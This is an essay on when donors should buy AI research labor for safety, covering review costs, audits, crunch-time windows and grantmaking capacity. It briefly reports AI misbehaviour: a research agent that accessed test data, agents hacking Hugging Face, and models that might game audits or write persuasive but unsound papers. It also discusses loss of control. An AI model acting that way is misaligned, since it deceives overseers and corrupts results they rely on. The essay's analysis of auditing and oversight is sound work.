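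### What checking costs

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that checking everything AI systems produce slows the research down, while no longer checking speeds it up but gives the systems enough power to take over.

Even a moderate amount of checking changes the price a lot. Suppose that a person who costs $150 an hour must spend one hour reviewing every ten hours of agent work, and that agents cost $4 an hour. Ten agent-hours then cost 10 × $4 + $150 = $190, or $19 each. Compared with a $150 researcher, the agent is about 8 times cheaper instead of about 38 times. In general,

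*real price of an agent-hour = agent's hourly price + reviewer's hourly wage ÷ agent-hours that one hour of review covers*

| Agent-hours per hour of review | Real price of an agent-hour | Advantage over a $150 researcher |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $4.00 | 38× |
| 100 | $5.50 | 27× |
| 40 | $7.75 | 19× |
| 10 | $19.00 | 7.9× |
| 5 | $34.00 | 4.4× |
| 2 | $79.00 | 1.9× |
| 1 | $154.00 | 0.97× |

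The table assumes that an agent gets as much done in an hour as a researcher and that the researcher's work needs no review. Researchers do check each other's work, so the second assumption slightly understates the agents' advantage. When one hour of review covers ten agent-hours, almost four-fifths of the money goes to the reviewer, so even free inference would raise the advantage only from 8 times to 10. Faster agents wouldn't necessarily help either, because each hour of their work would contain more to check.

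Reviewers also miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found only about a third of ten major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. If agents produce 100 results, 30 of them seriously flawed, and each review catches a third of the remaining flawed results, then 20 of the 90 results accepted after one review are still wrong, or 22%. Getting that share below 5% takes six reviews of every result. If each review takes an hour per ten agent-hours, six reviews raise the real price to $94 an agent-hour and shrink the advantage to 1.6 times. Even this estimate is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers miss different things. If most have the same blind spots, extra reviews add cost without catching much more.

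Good records make each hour of review more useful. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment on AI research systems in which auditors who saw only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the records of the work, accuracy rose to 81.5%. A donor who buys AI research should require the full logs, code and data along with the paper.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes *audit agents*, AI systems that search a project's saved records, trace claims back to their evidence and rerun analyses. In a small study, scientists with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed by hand. The audit agents also exposed a case in which a research agent had gained access to test data while developing a model. The team found the round where this happened, went back to an earlier version and redid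 the work. If tools like this let one hour of human review cover 40 agent-hours of research, and each of those hours needed another agent-hour of auditing, an hour of research would cost $11.75 ($4 for the research, $4 for the audit and $3.75 for human review). The cost advantage would then be about 13 times.

So far, AI reviewers help mostly with the well-defined parts of reviewing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a test on 72 student research projects in which agents reliably caught problems with code, data and technique but missed problems of interpretation and context. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that current research agents are also poor at locating cheating. The developers of FARS, an automated research system, hired human experts to review its papers because automated reviewers rarely provide the deep judgment needed to assess a paper's contribution (*FARS*, 2026).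 The time humans spend checking that agents did what they reported will therefore probably fall sooner and faster than the time they spend deciding what the results mean.

### Signs that agents are ready for a kind of work

A funder can buy automated safety research without first settling whether such research can be trusted in general. It can look for evidence that AI agents have become trustworthy at a particular kind of task, and could hold money in reserve until it has that evidence.

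One good test uses questions whose answers someone already knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after a model's training data ends, so the model can't have seen the results. They also suggest tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. If non-experts working with agents regularly reach conclusions that experts know are right, the funder has some reason to trust the same setup on questions nobody has answered yet.

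The funder could also test its reviewers by mixing results with known errors into their normal work and counting how many errors they catch. A high catch rate is most reassuring if it stays high as the volume of work grows and the errors get subtler.

Random audits can then estimate how many errors get through. The funder picks accepted results at random and pays a strong team to redo them, preferably with a different AI model. If *n* audits find no serious errors, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the serious error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Sixty clean audits would put it below 5%. At an assumed 20 hours each and $150 an hour, they would cost $180,000, which is very little for a donor planning to spend hundreds of millions. Getting below 1% would take 300 clean audits and $900,000. Auditors can count only the errors they recognize, and a clean sample means less if a model can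 tell which results people are likely to audit.

Reviewers' approval is weak evidence that AI agents' safety research is sound. Cotra pointed out that people who train an AI by rewarding the policy papers they like can end up with an AI that writes papers they find convincing, but they still won't know whether the policies work. The evidence would be stronger if AI developers changed how they train models because of agents' findings and the changes held up in later models.

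The table gives rough guesses at how long errors take to show up in different kinds of work, and what a funder could look for.

| Kind of work | When errors usually show up | Sign that agents are ready |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and running experiments | Hours to days | Independent reruns give the same results |
| Fixing known faults in models | Days to weeks | Fixes pass hidden tests and work on newer, larger models |
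| Interpreting experiments | Months | Agents correctly predict the results of new experiments |
| Policy and strategy | Years | Agents' forecasts come true more often than experts' forecasts |
| Judging whether a powerful model is safe | Possibly only after deployment | Only indirect signs, such as good judgment on similar questions with known answers |

Agents will become trustworthy at some kinds of work before others, mainly because some kinds give much faster feedback. Developers can use quick, reliable feedback to train agents, and funders can use it to check them, so ability and trust can grow together. Where feedback is slow or misleading, agents may become persuasive long before they are reliable. Cotra expects AI systems to do worse at tasks further from machine learning and software engineering, such as moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. During crunch time, people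 could direct some automated AI research toward improving AI at those tasks, but they would still need a way to tell whether it had worked.

A donor could fund AI agents today to run experiments on known faults and still pay people to interpret the results for years to come. It is harder to plan how to spend money saved for judging whether powerful models are safe, because the clearest evidence that agents can do that job may come too late to act on.

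## How long the labor can be bought before it is too late

The window for buying AI research labor opens at a different time for each kind of work, and it has arguably already opened for fixing known faults in small models. It closes if humans lose control of AI systems, if developers settle how to build advanced AI before researchers finish the work that should have guided them, or if other people solve the problem first.

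Donors may have less time to buy the labor, because AI companies can stop selling it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company with a big lead might keep its best systems to itself and sell only ones slightly better than its competitors'. Or it could keep selling but charge far more. She expects the start of crunch time to be fairly open and commercial, with the leading companies within about a month of each other. She is much less sure what happens after that.

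Her doubt comes from how accelerating growth affects the gap between leaders and followers. Two companies that both grow at a steady 2% keep the same ratio between them, but if growth speeds up, the leader pulls away even when the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's capability equals 1 ÷ (months left until its growth becomes explosive), and that its rival is one month behind. With twelve months left, the leader is 13 ÷ 12, or about 8%, ahead. With two months left it is 50% ahead, and with one month left it is twice as capable and has much less reason to sell its best model to anyone.

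### What has to be true for the plan to work

Cotra wants companies and funders, once crunch time starts, to redirect as much AI labor as they can from improving AI to protecting people from the next generation of it. For this to work, there has to be a period when AI systems are good enough to transform safety research but not yet uncontrollable. People have to notice that period coming, and it has to last at least six months to a year even if nobody slows AI down. If AI went from passing some threshold of generality to vast superintelligence in days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice until it was too late.

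It may be hard to notice when AI starts to speed up AI research. Benchmark scores level off near the maximum, and so do scores on the harder benchmarks that replace them. Cotra doubts that even a perfect score on the benchmarks of 2025 would have shown that a model could threaten the world. Companies also tend to publish scores when they release a model, and by then they may have used it internally for months. She would like them to publish their best internal scores every three months, along with the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews, because a company's speed is limited while people have to approve every change. The clearest sign would be researchers inside a company making discoveries faster than before, but it would come late, and companies have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

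A recent technical change may make it harder to see the deadline approaching. Models usually do better on hard problems when they can use more computing. Early reasoning models stopped improving once they used more computing on a task than they ever had in training, so a model trained with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task did no better with a million. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, a November 2026 essay for Forethought, James Tillman argues that some newer models keep improving far beyond that point, which he calls *compute extrapolation*. He thinks AI companies began to master it only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

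Compute extrapolation would let a company spend an enormous amount on a single problem, such as finding a more efficient training algorithm, without first paying to train the model on many equally expensive problems. It would also make safety testing harder, because if a test costs $50 per task at ordinary settings, testing the model with 10,000 times the computing costs $500,000 per task. Outsiders mostly can't tell how far a model extrapolates, since they don't know how much computing it used per task in training. A funder who waits for public evidence of crunch time may therefore get less warning than Cotra's plan assumes.

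### Abilities that arrive in the wrong order

Tillman expects compute extrapolation to go furthest where progress is easy to recognize, as in mathematics and hacking. Progress is harder to recognize in much of alignment, so AI progress could speed up before the most important safety work does.

Cotra described an extreme version to 80,000 Hours. AI systems might become superb at AI research but poor at everything else, including safety research that looks very similar to it. Perhaps they could only make the next generation learn from fewer examples. People with billions of dollars ready could then know for six months or a year that crunch time had started and have nothing useful to buy.

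Wiblin objected that such a narrow system wouldn't be dangerous in itself. Cotra answered that the danger comes at the end, from the model the system produces. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is very good at that task but has no broad awareness of the world. A similarly narrow AI researcher might find a new training method by something close to blind search, and the resulting model could become broadly capable very quickly. Funders who had saved their money would then have almost no time to spend it on useful AI labor before it was too late.

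This extreme looks fairly unlikely. A lot of safety research is ordinary machine learning work, and Cotra said friends of hers who do it were already getting big speedups from AI in 2025. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 also found useful fixes for alignment faults, while other tests at the time showed agents still struggling to invent new training methods. Milder versions of the problem are more plausible, in which AI research advances quickly while AI systems remain mediocre at policy or philosophy.

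Harmful abilities could also arrive before the defenses against them. An AI model that specializes in designing viruses might come before one that understands medicine and society well enough to work out countermeasures. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #181* (August 2026) that AI has now created viruses that do not exist in nature, though these seem harmless. Even an AI that designed an excellent protective device might be no help in running the factories that have to make billions of them.

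A company can also delay the release of a useful model because it might have dangerous abilities. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had hacking abilities at the critical level, the highest in its safety framework. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and delayed the release. Epoch was testing GPT-6 Astra by October, so outsiders did not wait long. A longer delay during crunch time could use up much of the time a donor has to buy useful AI labor.

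Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because AI companies won't put much labor into safety. They say they will use AI to make AI safer, but they haven't said how much labor they will commit, and they will face intense competition. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might assign 100 of them to safety. If so, outside money would matter more, because a donor who could buy the work of another 1,000 would raise the total from 100 to 1,100.

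### When safety work is needed most

Researchers sometimes use the term *safety tax* for the extra resources needed to make an AI system safe as well as capable. The tax is probably low at first, because systems about as clever as people would struggle to build an independent power base or run a secret AI laboratory, which limits the damage they could do. It may be low again for systems far beyond human ability, because earlier AI systems may by then have worked out how to build minds that are safe by design. The most dangerous period is probably in between, when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent and nobody has finished working out how to build such minds.

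The ability to pay the tax changes at the same time. Suppose a company needs one unit of safety work for every ten units of capability work. If people do all the work, safety takes 1/11 of the research budget, or 9%. Suppose AI then makes each dollar of capability research ten times as productive, but each dollar of safety research only three times as productive. To keep the same ratio of work, the company has to spend 25% of its budget on safety. If the speedups were reversed, it would need to spend only 3%.

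The unfavorable case is most likely in that same middle period. AI systems may automate capability research before safety research, because success is easier to measure in capability research. A funder would then want to buy most of its labor before the tax peaks, and to spend some of the money making safety research easier to automate. AI that helped rival companies or governments reach agreements could also help, since a company can accept a high tax without falling behind if it knows its competitors are accepting one too.

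Nobody has data on the shape of this curve. The curve could stay high if each new AI design made the old safety methods useless, or if superintelligent systems were bad at philosophy.

### When AI research will be automated

In 2025, Cotra expected that by the early 2030s AI would probably be better than the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely from a computer. She thought AI systems might then need only a year or two to control enough robots to build more chips and robots. Crunch time could come earlier, because AI doesn't have to beat the best virologists before it can speed up AI research.

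*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. By one count that Mowshowitz cites, 19 of its 24 predictions for 2026 had come true by mid-August. He adds that AI has had less practical impact so far than he would have expected from such capable models. The forecast for 2027 could still be wrong, because it may take longer than the scenario assumes to get from agents that finish well-defined tasks to agents that can run a whole research program.

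AI companies now discuss automated AI research as something they must budget for. In a public letter in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta needs to put enough computing power into *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that improves AI, to keep pace with others. The letter shows what Meta plans to spend on but gives no date, and Mowshowitz doubts that Meta is keeping pace.

Evidence on whether AI makes researchers more productive is mixed. In an early trial by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, programmers who could use AI worked more slowly than those who couldn't. Cotra discussed the trial in 2025 and did not expect the slowdown to last. By August 2026, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI agents, reported that Claude had finally begun to speed up his research meaningfully in the last few months. This is only one person's report, but he does conceptual research,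 where people expected AI to be least useful.

These signs don't support a precise date, given Epoch's finding that the best models still fall short of its employees' standard. A donor should probably plan for crunch time to start anywhere from 2027 to the early 2030s. If it starts in 2027, the reserve has to be ready to spend within months.

### Whether AGI is a deadline

Many donors who want to give quickly treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point after which their money won't matter. AGI usually means AI that can do anything people can do, but many people use the term more loosely. Cotra described a 2024 conference panel where seven or eight of about ten speakers thought AGI in that strong sense was more likely than not by 2030. Eight of them also thought that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over ten years. When she questioned some of them, they switched to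 a much weaker definition. Donors will find it hard to plan around AGI as a deadline if people can't agree on what counts as AGI.

MacAskill rejects the deadline and, according to Forethought, argues that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. Once intellectual labor is abundant, relative prices will shift, and funders who adapt faster than large institutions may find "crazy philanthropic bargains." They could direct AI researchers to information security, interpretability and defenses against engineered diseases. They could also pay for work in neglected fields that need little more than thinking, such as population ethics or social choice theory, which studies how groups can turn their members' preferences into decisions.

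Mowshowitz finds this so wrong that he can't work out how MacAskill reached this conclusion. In *AI #181* he says that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible to make the explosion go well. He argues that once it is under way, either people will be dead or will have lost control, or things will be going well, money will be abundant and the best opportunities will have passed. He accepts that donors may hedge across possible futures and save for their own needs.

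Manifund raises a related objection. MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually let an aligned AI run a foundation. Manifund asks whether donors who wait for AI that good, and then give it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, have simply let AI take over.

Part of the disagreement is about what the money is for. Carol N, who posted the reply on a forum, explains in a comment under Manifund's post that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are. He therefore puts more weight on reaching one of the best futures than on survival itself. A simple model shows why this matters:

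*expected value = chance of survival × quality of the future if humanity survives*

Quality here runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best future people could achieve. The two donors below are hypothetical, and neither represents MacAskill's or Mowshowitz's estimates.

| | Donor A | Donor B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 80% | 50% |
| Quality if humanity survives | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Gain from adding 5 points to the chance of survival | 0.010 | 0.045 |
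| Gain from adding 0.05 to quality | 0.040 | 0.025 |

Donor A gains four times as much from improving the future as from making survival more likely. Donor B gains almost twice as much from making survival more likely, and that work has to be done before the danger arrives.

Donor A still needs another reason to wait, because caring about quality doesn't make it easier to influence later. MacAskill's side can point to questions that may stay open well into an intelligence explosion, such as how to share the resources of space. But other questions that affect quality could be settled early, and later donations might change very little if a small group used AI to seize power or society locked in one set of values. In the comments on Manifund's post, one listener complained that MacAskill hardly mentions risk in the podcast. His case would be stronger if he had said how much of the saved money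 he expects to be worthless because things go badly before it is spent.

The dispute is mainly about large donors, since small ones have less reason to wait. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (May 2026), Jeff Kaufman says his family is drawing down $72,000 of ordinary savings to give more because they see now as a key window for giving. They are still putting about $51,600 into retirement accounts.

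A large donor can set different deadlines for different kinds of work. Research on controlling the first dangerous AI systems has a hard deadline, though nobody knows the date. Work on how to govern a world with advanced AI may have a later deadline, so a donor can reasonably save more money for it.

### Steps that money can't speed up

According to Forethought, MacAskill worries that his argument for waiting might fail if funders can only learn to spend large sums well through a series of real-world experiences. A funder would have to make a grant and see what happens before applying the lesson to the next one, and AI labor can't shorten that wait. MacAskill (2025) had already argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people can't always leave the challenges of that period to future AI systems.

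Cotra gave 80,000 Hours other examples. Factories need time to make protective equipment. AI might quickly work out an agreement that suits both the United States and China, but officials from both countries would still have to meet, argue over it and ratify it. A deep theoretical problem may also need three or four insights that each depend on the one before, so a hundred AI agents could search for the first insight together, but none could start on the second until someone found the first.

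A rough formula for this kind of project is

*time needed = number of steps × (unavoidable wait + search work ÷ number of agents)*

Suppose a problem takes four steps, and each step needs a one-month experiment and 100 agent-months of searching. With 100 agents, the project takes 4 × (1 + 1) = 8 months. With 1,000 agents it takes 4.4 months, and with any number of agents it takes at least four. Only the larger team would finish in a six-month window, and no team of any size would finish in a three-month window. At $4 an hour, the inference for all 400 agent-months costs only about $1.2 million, so time is the limiting factor here.

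Adding chips speeds up a single agent only up to a point. A language model writes one token after another, so twice as many chips won't necessarily produce an answer in half the time.

### How fast a funder could spend

The funder also has to speed up its spending. Suppose it spends $20 million a month on AI labor when crunch time starts and doubles that rate every two months. It would spend $40 million in the first two months, $80 million in the next two and $160 million in the two after that, for a total of $280 million in half a year. The table compares this with doubling every month.

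| Length of window | Total spent, doubling every two months | Total spent, doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $80 million | $140 million |
| 6 months | $280 million | $1.26 billion |
| 9 months | $920 million | $10.2 billion |
| 12 months | $2.52 billion | about $82 billion |

At the slower pace, a donor with $1 billion would run out of money in the tenth month. If the window closed after six months, $720 million would be unspent. To spend the whole billion in those six months, the donor would have to start at about $71 million a month or double the spending rate more often.

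A donor's starting rate depends on how much they were giving beforehand. A donor who gives 5% of a billion dollars over the three years to the end of 2029 is spending about $1.4 million a month. If that rate doubles every two months, it takes almost eight months to reach $20 million a month. A donor who gives 50% over the same three years is spending about $14 million a month and reaches $20 million in about a month. A large reserve is therefore hard to use in a short window if the funder has had little practice spending.

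A funder that tried to skip the ramp-up by placing a huge order for inference on the first day would still need problems worth working on, tests for the answers and people to check them. At the slower pace, it would spend $640 million in the twelfth month. At $19 per agent-hour, which includes an hour of human review for every ten agent-hours, that buys about 34 million agent-hours. Checking them would take around 21,000 full-time reviewers. The faster pace requires spending $41 billion that month, which looks impossible unless AI systems do nearly all the checking and much of the management.

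### What a slowdown would change

If an agreement stretched the window from six months to twelve, the funder who doubles spending every two months could spend nine times as much in total. The extra six months would also allow more of the experiments, negotiations and factory work that money can't speed up.

Cotra would choose a middle course between the default in crunch time, when almost all AI labor would go into making AI better, and a full pause, when none of it would. AI would advance slowly over ten years or more, and the freed labor would go into protective work. She prefers this to a long pause followed by a sudden jump. It might even be worth pushing AI a little further first, if that produced systems that people could still control and that were much better at defending against disease.

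More than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July 2026 urging the White House to slow their companies down, according to Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a commentary hostile to effective altruism. A slowdown would be difficult to arrange. Cotra thinks a contract between companies to spend half their computing on safety would probably break antitrust law. A government that required the same thing would have to define safety research and hire inspectors with the technical skill to recognize it.

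A slowdown that restricted access to the best models could make a reserve less useful, since outside researchers might lose access too. Donors who plan to buy AI labor therefore have an interest in how any agreement treats safety research. If researchers kept good access, a long slowdown would make the reserve much easier to use. A billion dollars spread over ten years is about $8 million a month, which is slow enough for a funder to check results and learn from its mistakes before making the next grants.

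## What has to be paid for early

Saving makes sense for work that AI agents will do more cheaply in a few years. Other work takes years no matter who does it, and a donor who starts late can't make up the lost time with more money. Writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) debated which work to do first long before AI agents could do any of it.

### Two arguments about timing

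In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord first gives a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. People see a distant danger less clearly than a close one. Someone who starts work early may pick the wrong danger or approach, or do something others would have done anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

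Ord then gave four reasons to act early. *Course setting* means finding out that a field is heading the wrong way and redirecting it, which helps more the sooner it happens. *Self-improvement* means gaining lasting skills, influence or efficiency. *Growth* means using labor now to get more labor later, and Ord guessed that an extra hour spent recruiting people early could produce a hundred hours of later work. *Serial depth* means that some work has stages that must be done in order, as a skyscraper is built floor by floor. He was least sure about serial depth, since the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

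Ord would therefore spend the early years mostly on setting direction, building skills and growing the field, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is real or persuades mainstream academics to join.

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to do more direct research early. Nobody knows when the danger will arrive. If it arrives late, many other people will have worked on it by then, but if it arrives soon, only the people working now can help. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total work, so going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. One more year of work then counts for most where there is least of it. He compared research for the case where AI comes within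 20 years with research for the case where it comes 20 to 70 years out:

*value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of soon work ÷ relevance of later work) × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon)*

Cotton-Barratt uses relevance to correct for nearsightedness. The median guesses of his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, making research for the early case about three times as valuable as research for the later case, even though they thought the early case much less likely. In a second model, where today's work makes the field grow, research for the later case came out about 1.5 times as valuable. Only five to eight people supplied each number, and their guesses for the last factor ranged from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the two kinds of work were of similar value and that people might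 be neglecting the early case.

### What cheap AI labor changes

Both writers were planning decades ahead. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. If a field grows by 20% a year, one early recruit turns into 237 people after 30 years but only about two after four. With crunch time possibly a few years away, recruiting is still worthwhile, but mostly for the people it brings in directly.

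Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to wait now that researchers can experiment on models that resemble the dangerous ones. But cheap AI labor strengthens another reason to wait, which Ord mentions only briefly. People might later be able to do the same work more easily with better tools.

Cheap AI labor also changes Cotton-Barratt's result. Suppose people do 1 unit of work if AI comes soon and 10 if it comes later, and that donors can buy another 100 units of AI labor just before the deadline in either case. The last factor falls from 10 to 110 ÷ 101, or 1.09, and the answer falls from 3.3 to 0.36. In the early case, one more unit of human research today is worth 99% less than it would be without the AI labor. This assumes that agents can do the work, that people can trust it, and that it arrives in time. For work where any of these assumptions is false, only today's researchers can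 help in the early case.

A donor can put these considerations together for a single grant:

*advantage of waiting = how much more a dollar buys later × (chance that the late purchase helps ÷ chance that the early purchase helps)*

If the result is above 1, the donor should wait. Investment returns would raise every result by the same factor, so they could push more results above 1 but wouldn't change their order. The 8 in the table is the price advantage of agents when a person spends an hour reviewing every ten hours of agent work. The other numbers are guesses, and a donor should replace them.

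| Purchase | Dollar buys later | Chance late purchase helps | Chance early purchase helps | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on known faults | 8× | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| New research organization | 2× | 15% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Stockpile of protective equipment | 1.5× | 20% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Campaign for the 2028 election, paid for in 2029 | Any | 0% | 10% | 0 |

A Taipei Times (2024) column suggests a simpler rule. If AI will halve the cost of fixing a problem within ten years, donors can put off problems that people can still reverse later, such as a bad benchmark that someone could replace in a month. They can then concentrate on problems that people can't reverse, such as a bad election result that a country has to live with for years.

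### People and organizations

In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. MATS started with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A donor with a hundred times as much money in 2026 could expand the program but couldn't buy the work those alumni had already done.

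Berger picked this example because it succeeded. A fair test would also include the small early grants that achieved nothing or did harm. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says Coefficient's grant to OpenAI looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

New organizations also take time to build. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that money today is worth more to an organization than money in two years, because the organization needs time to hire, expand and make plans. Coefficient has an interest in defending its own spending, but Berger also says he would accept slower growth in AI giving in 2026 if it meant more capacity later. He says that helping to create an organization takes far more staff time per dollar at first than enlarging an existing one.

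AI agents could shorten some of this lead time. They can already write code and draft plans, and a founder with a hundred good agents might not need to hire many people. If agents replace most staff by crunch time, founding organizations early matters much less, which is what MacAskill expects. But a donor has to start a year or more ahead if organizations still depend on people who have learned to work together.

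Earning outsiders' trust is probably harder to speed up. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, helped conduct an independent investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A company is unlikely to give that kind of access to a group it has never heard of. An organization founded during crunch time would have no reputation, though this one case can't show how long it takes to build one.

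### The shortage of grantmakers

Donors also need people who can find good projects. Jake Mendel (2025) wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that his technical safety team would give over $140 million that year with three grant investigators. The team ended up giving $157 million across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024, according to Berger's letter. That is about $52 million per investigator, and more than one grant a week each. These averages overstate the load somewhat because generalist colleagues help with large grants.

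Mendel reports that the team tripled in size in a year, its grants roughly tripled, and its impact per dollar stayed about the same. If he is right about impact, staff time was limiting the team's grantmaking. Coefficient Giving made the same claim in a 2026 hiring notice and reported an average of at least $10 million a year per grantmaker. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new hire on Coefficient Giving's AI teams would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and each unfilled post usually leaves that money unspent for another year.

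The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives rough figures for other funders. The last column divides expected giving by staff.

| Funder | Expected AI safety giving in 2026 | Staff | Giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million | 13 | $27 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 8 | $12.5 million |

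The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that the shortage was real. He named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, who place millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. Coefficient did not discuss those five in its reply, but said that a good organization may still be short of money because it wants other funders, has further uses for money that fall below Coefficient's standard, or is waiting for staff to review it. Coefficient also said that most of the new staff time would go into spotting gaps and recruiting founders, which takes much longer than judging applications. So the shortage is mainly of people who can create new projects, and a donor who only wants to enlarge good existing groups can probably do so quickly.

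Coefficient's speed in 2026 also suggests that practice helps a funder make grants faster. In 2025 Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a proposal at Coefficient usually passed through two to four layers of staff. A typical grant now needs one sign-off besides the investigator's. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. Much of the increase came from larger grants, and it is too early to know how good they are. Coefficient had been making AI grants for more than ten years, so a new foundation may not be able to speed up as fast.

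Manifund argues that donors should give more now, partly so they can look back at what worked. If a grant takes two years to show results, a funder that starts in 2027 won't start learning from its grants until 2029, perhaps after crunch time has begun.

AI might not relieve this shortage in time. Cotra worried that agents could excel at mathematics and technical safety but still make bad mistakes as grantmakers. Her employer would then have plenty of AI labor to buy but no quick way to approve the purchase, because nobody would trust a junior employee to start a billion-dollar grant. Wiblin added that a funder might hesitate for a long time for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Funders can decide in advance who may approve such a grant and on what evidence.

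### Equipment, elections and agreements

Cotra's main example of early spending was stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines. AI may become good at creating biological dangers before it is much help in running factories. Suppose a donor wants reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers, and each factory takes a year to build and then makes a million a month. Five factories would finish in 22 months and ten in 17, but adding more could never bring the total below a year. Robots might eventually shorten this, but a donor can't count on having them.

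Coefficient's biosecurity plan also covers making buildings safer against airborne disease, detecting unknown pathogens and developing treatments quickly. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* adds two other slow projects, growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. A crop trial takes a growing season no matter how many AI agents analyze the results. The agents can do much of the design work later, so a donor could pay now for factories and test sites that can switch to better designs.

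Money meant to influence an election has to be spent before the vote. Manifund cites the $20 billion of spending on the 2026 US election as an obvious place for donors to give more, but that chance has passed. The next president takes office in January 2029 and could be in charge during an intelligence explosion, so donors who want to influence who wins have to spend the money before November 2028. American charities may not take part in election campaigns, so a donor who puts the whole reserve into a foundation can't spend any of it this way.

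A 2026 essay in the newsletter The Counterfactual argues that media, lobbying and campaigns could absorb billions of dollars immediately because those industries already exist. For the same reason, most of them will also be easy to fund later. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement, for example, costs about $10 million and is for sale every year. The case for paying early is stronger for coalitions and relationships with lawmakers, which take many meetings to build.

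The essay puts the AI industry's federal lobbying at $105 million in 2025, compared with $310,000 for one safety group, the CAIS Action Fund. Comparing a whole industry with a single group exaggerates the gap. The essay also notes that the government loosened chip export controls after Nvidia greatly increased its lobbying, but the timing alone doesn't show that the lobbying caused the change. Donors have good evidence that companies think early political spending works, but weaker evidence that the companies are right.

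Public concern may also take years to build. In a spring 2026 Yale poll cited in the essay, 24% of voters treated AI as an important issue, compared with 84% for the cost of living. Advertising doesn't reliably raise concern. A recent documentary about AI safety, made by an Oscar-winning director, sold only about 64,000 tickets in American theaters. Campaigners can also move too early. Cotton-Barratt warned that if campaigners in a large effort seem certain that AI is coming soon and it doesn't, people may listen less later. Diplomats also need to know each other and have draft terms ready before a crisis, but they can't settle many details until they know what the systems can do.

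### Tests for AI agents to work on

Agents make the most progress on problems that have good tests, which is a reason to pay for tests early. But agents can increasingly write test code themselves, and tests go out of date. Berger notes that METR is struggling to continue its best-known measurement, the length of task that AI can complete, because models now succeed on too many of its tasks. A donor who bought a thousand test questions in 2024 might have few useful ones left by crunch time.

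Work that needs people or a long record is worth funding early. Experts can write down their judgments on difficult cases before any model has influenced them. Researchers can make predictions about future models and later check which tests gave correct predictions. They can also measure each new model when it comes out, since the company may withdraw it before anyone wants the data. Cotra suggests that funders keep checking how much of their grantees' work AI can do. A funder with three years of such checks could tell a real jump in ability from a misleading demonstration.

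### Is ordinary giving also preparation?

MacAskill divides philanthropy into three categories: funding whatever a donor would have funded anyway, investing in order to give more later, and spending now on things that let the donor give more, better and faster at the crucial point. He thinks the last will often look best. Manifund agrees, but thinks such spending is "quite similar" to ordinary giving, because ordinary grants also create organizations and teach funders what works.

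Four recent Coefficient grants are a good test of this.

| Grant | What has to start early | What later money could buy |
|---|---|---|
| $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving | Recruiting a team and agreeing on research directions | Well-defined experiments |
| Over $70 million in two years for Redwood Research | Senior judgment and standing with AI companies | Coding and running experiments |
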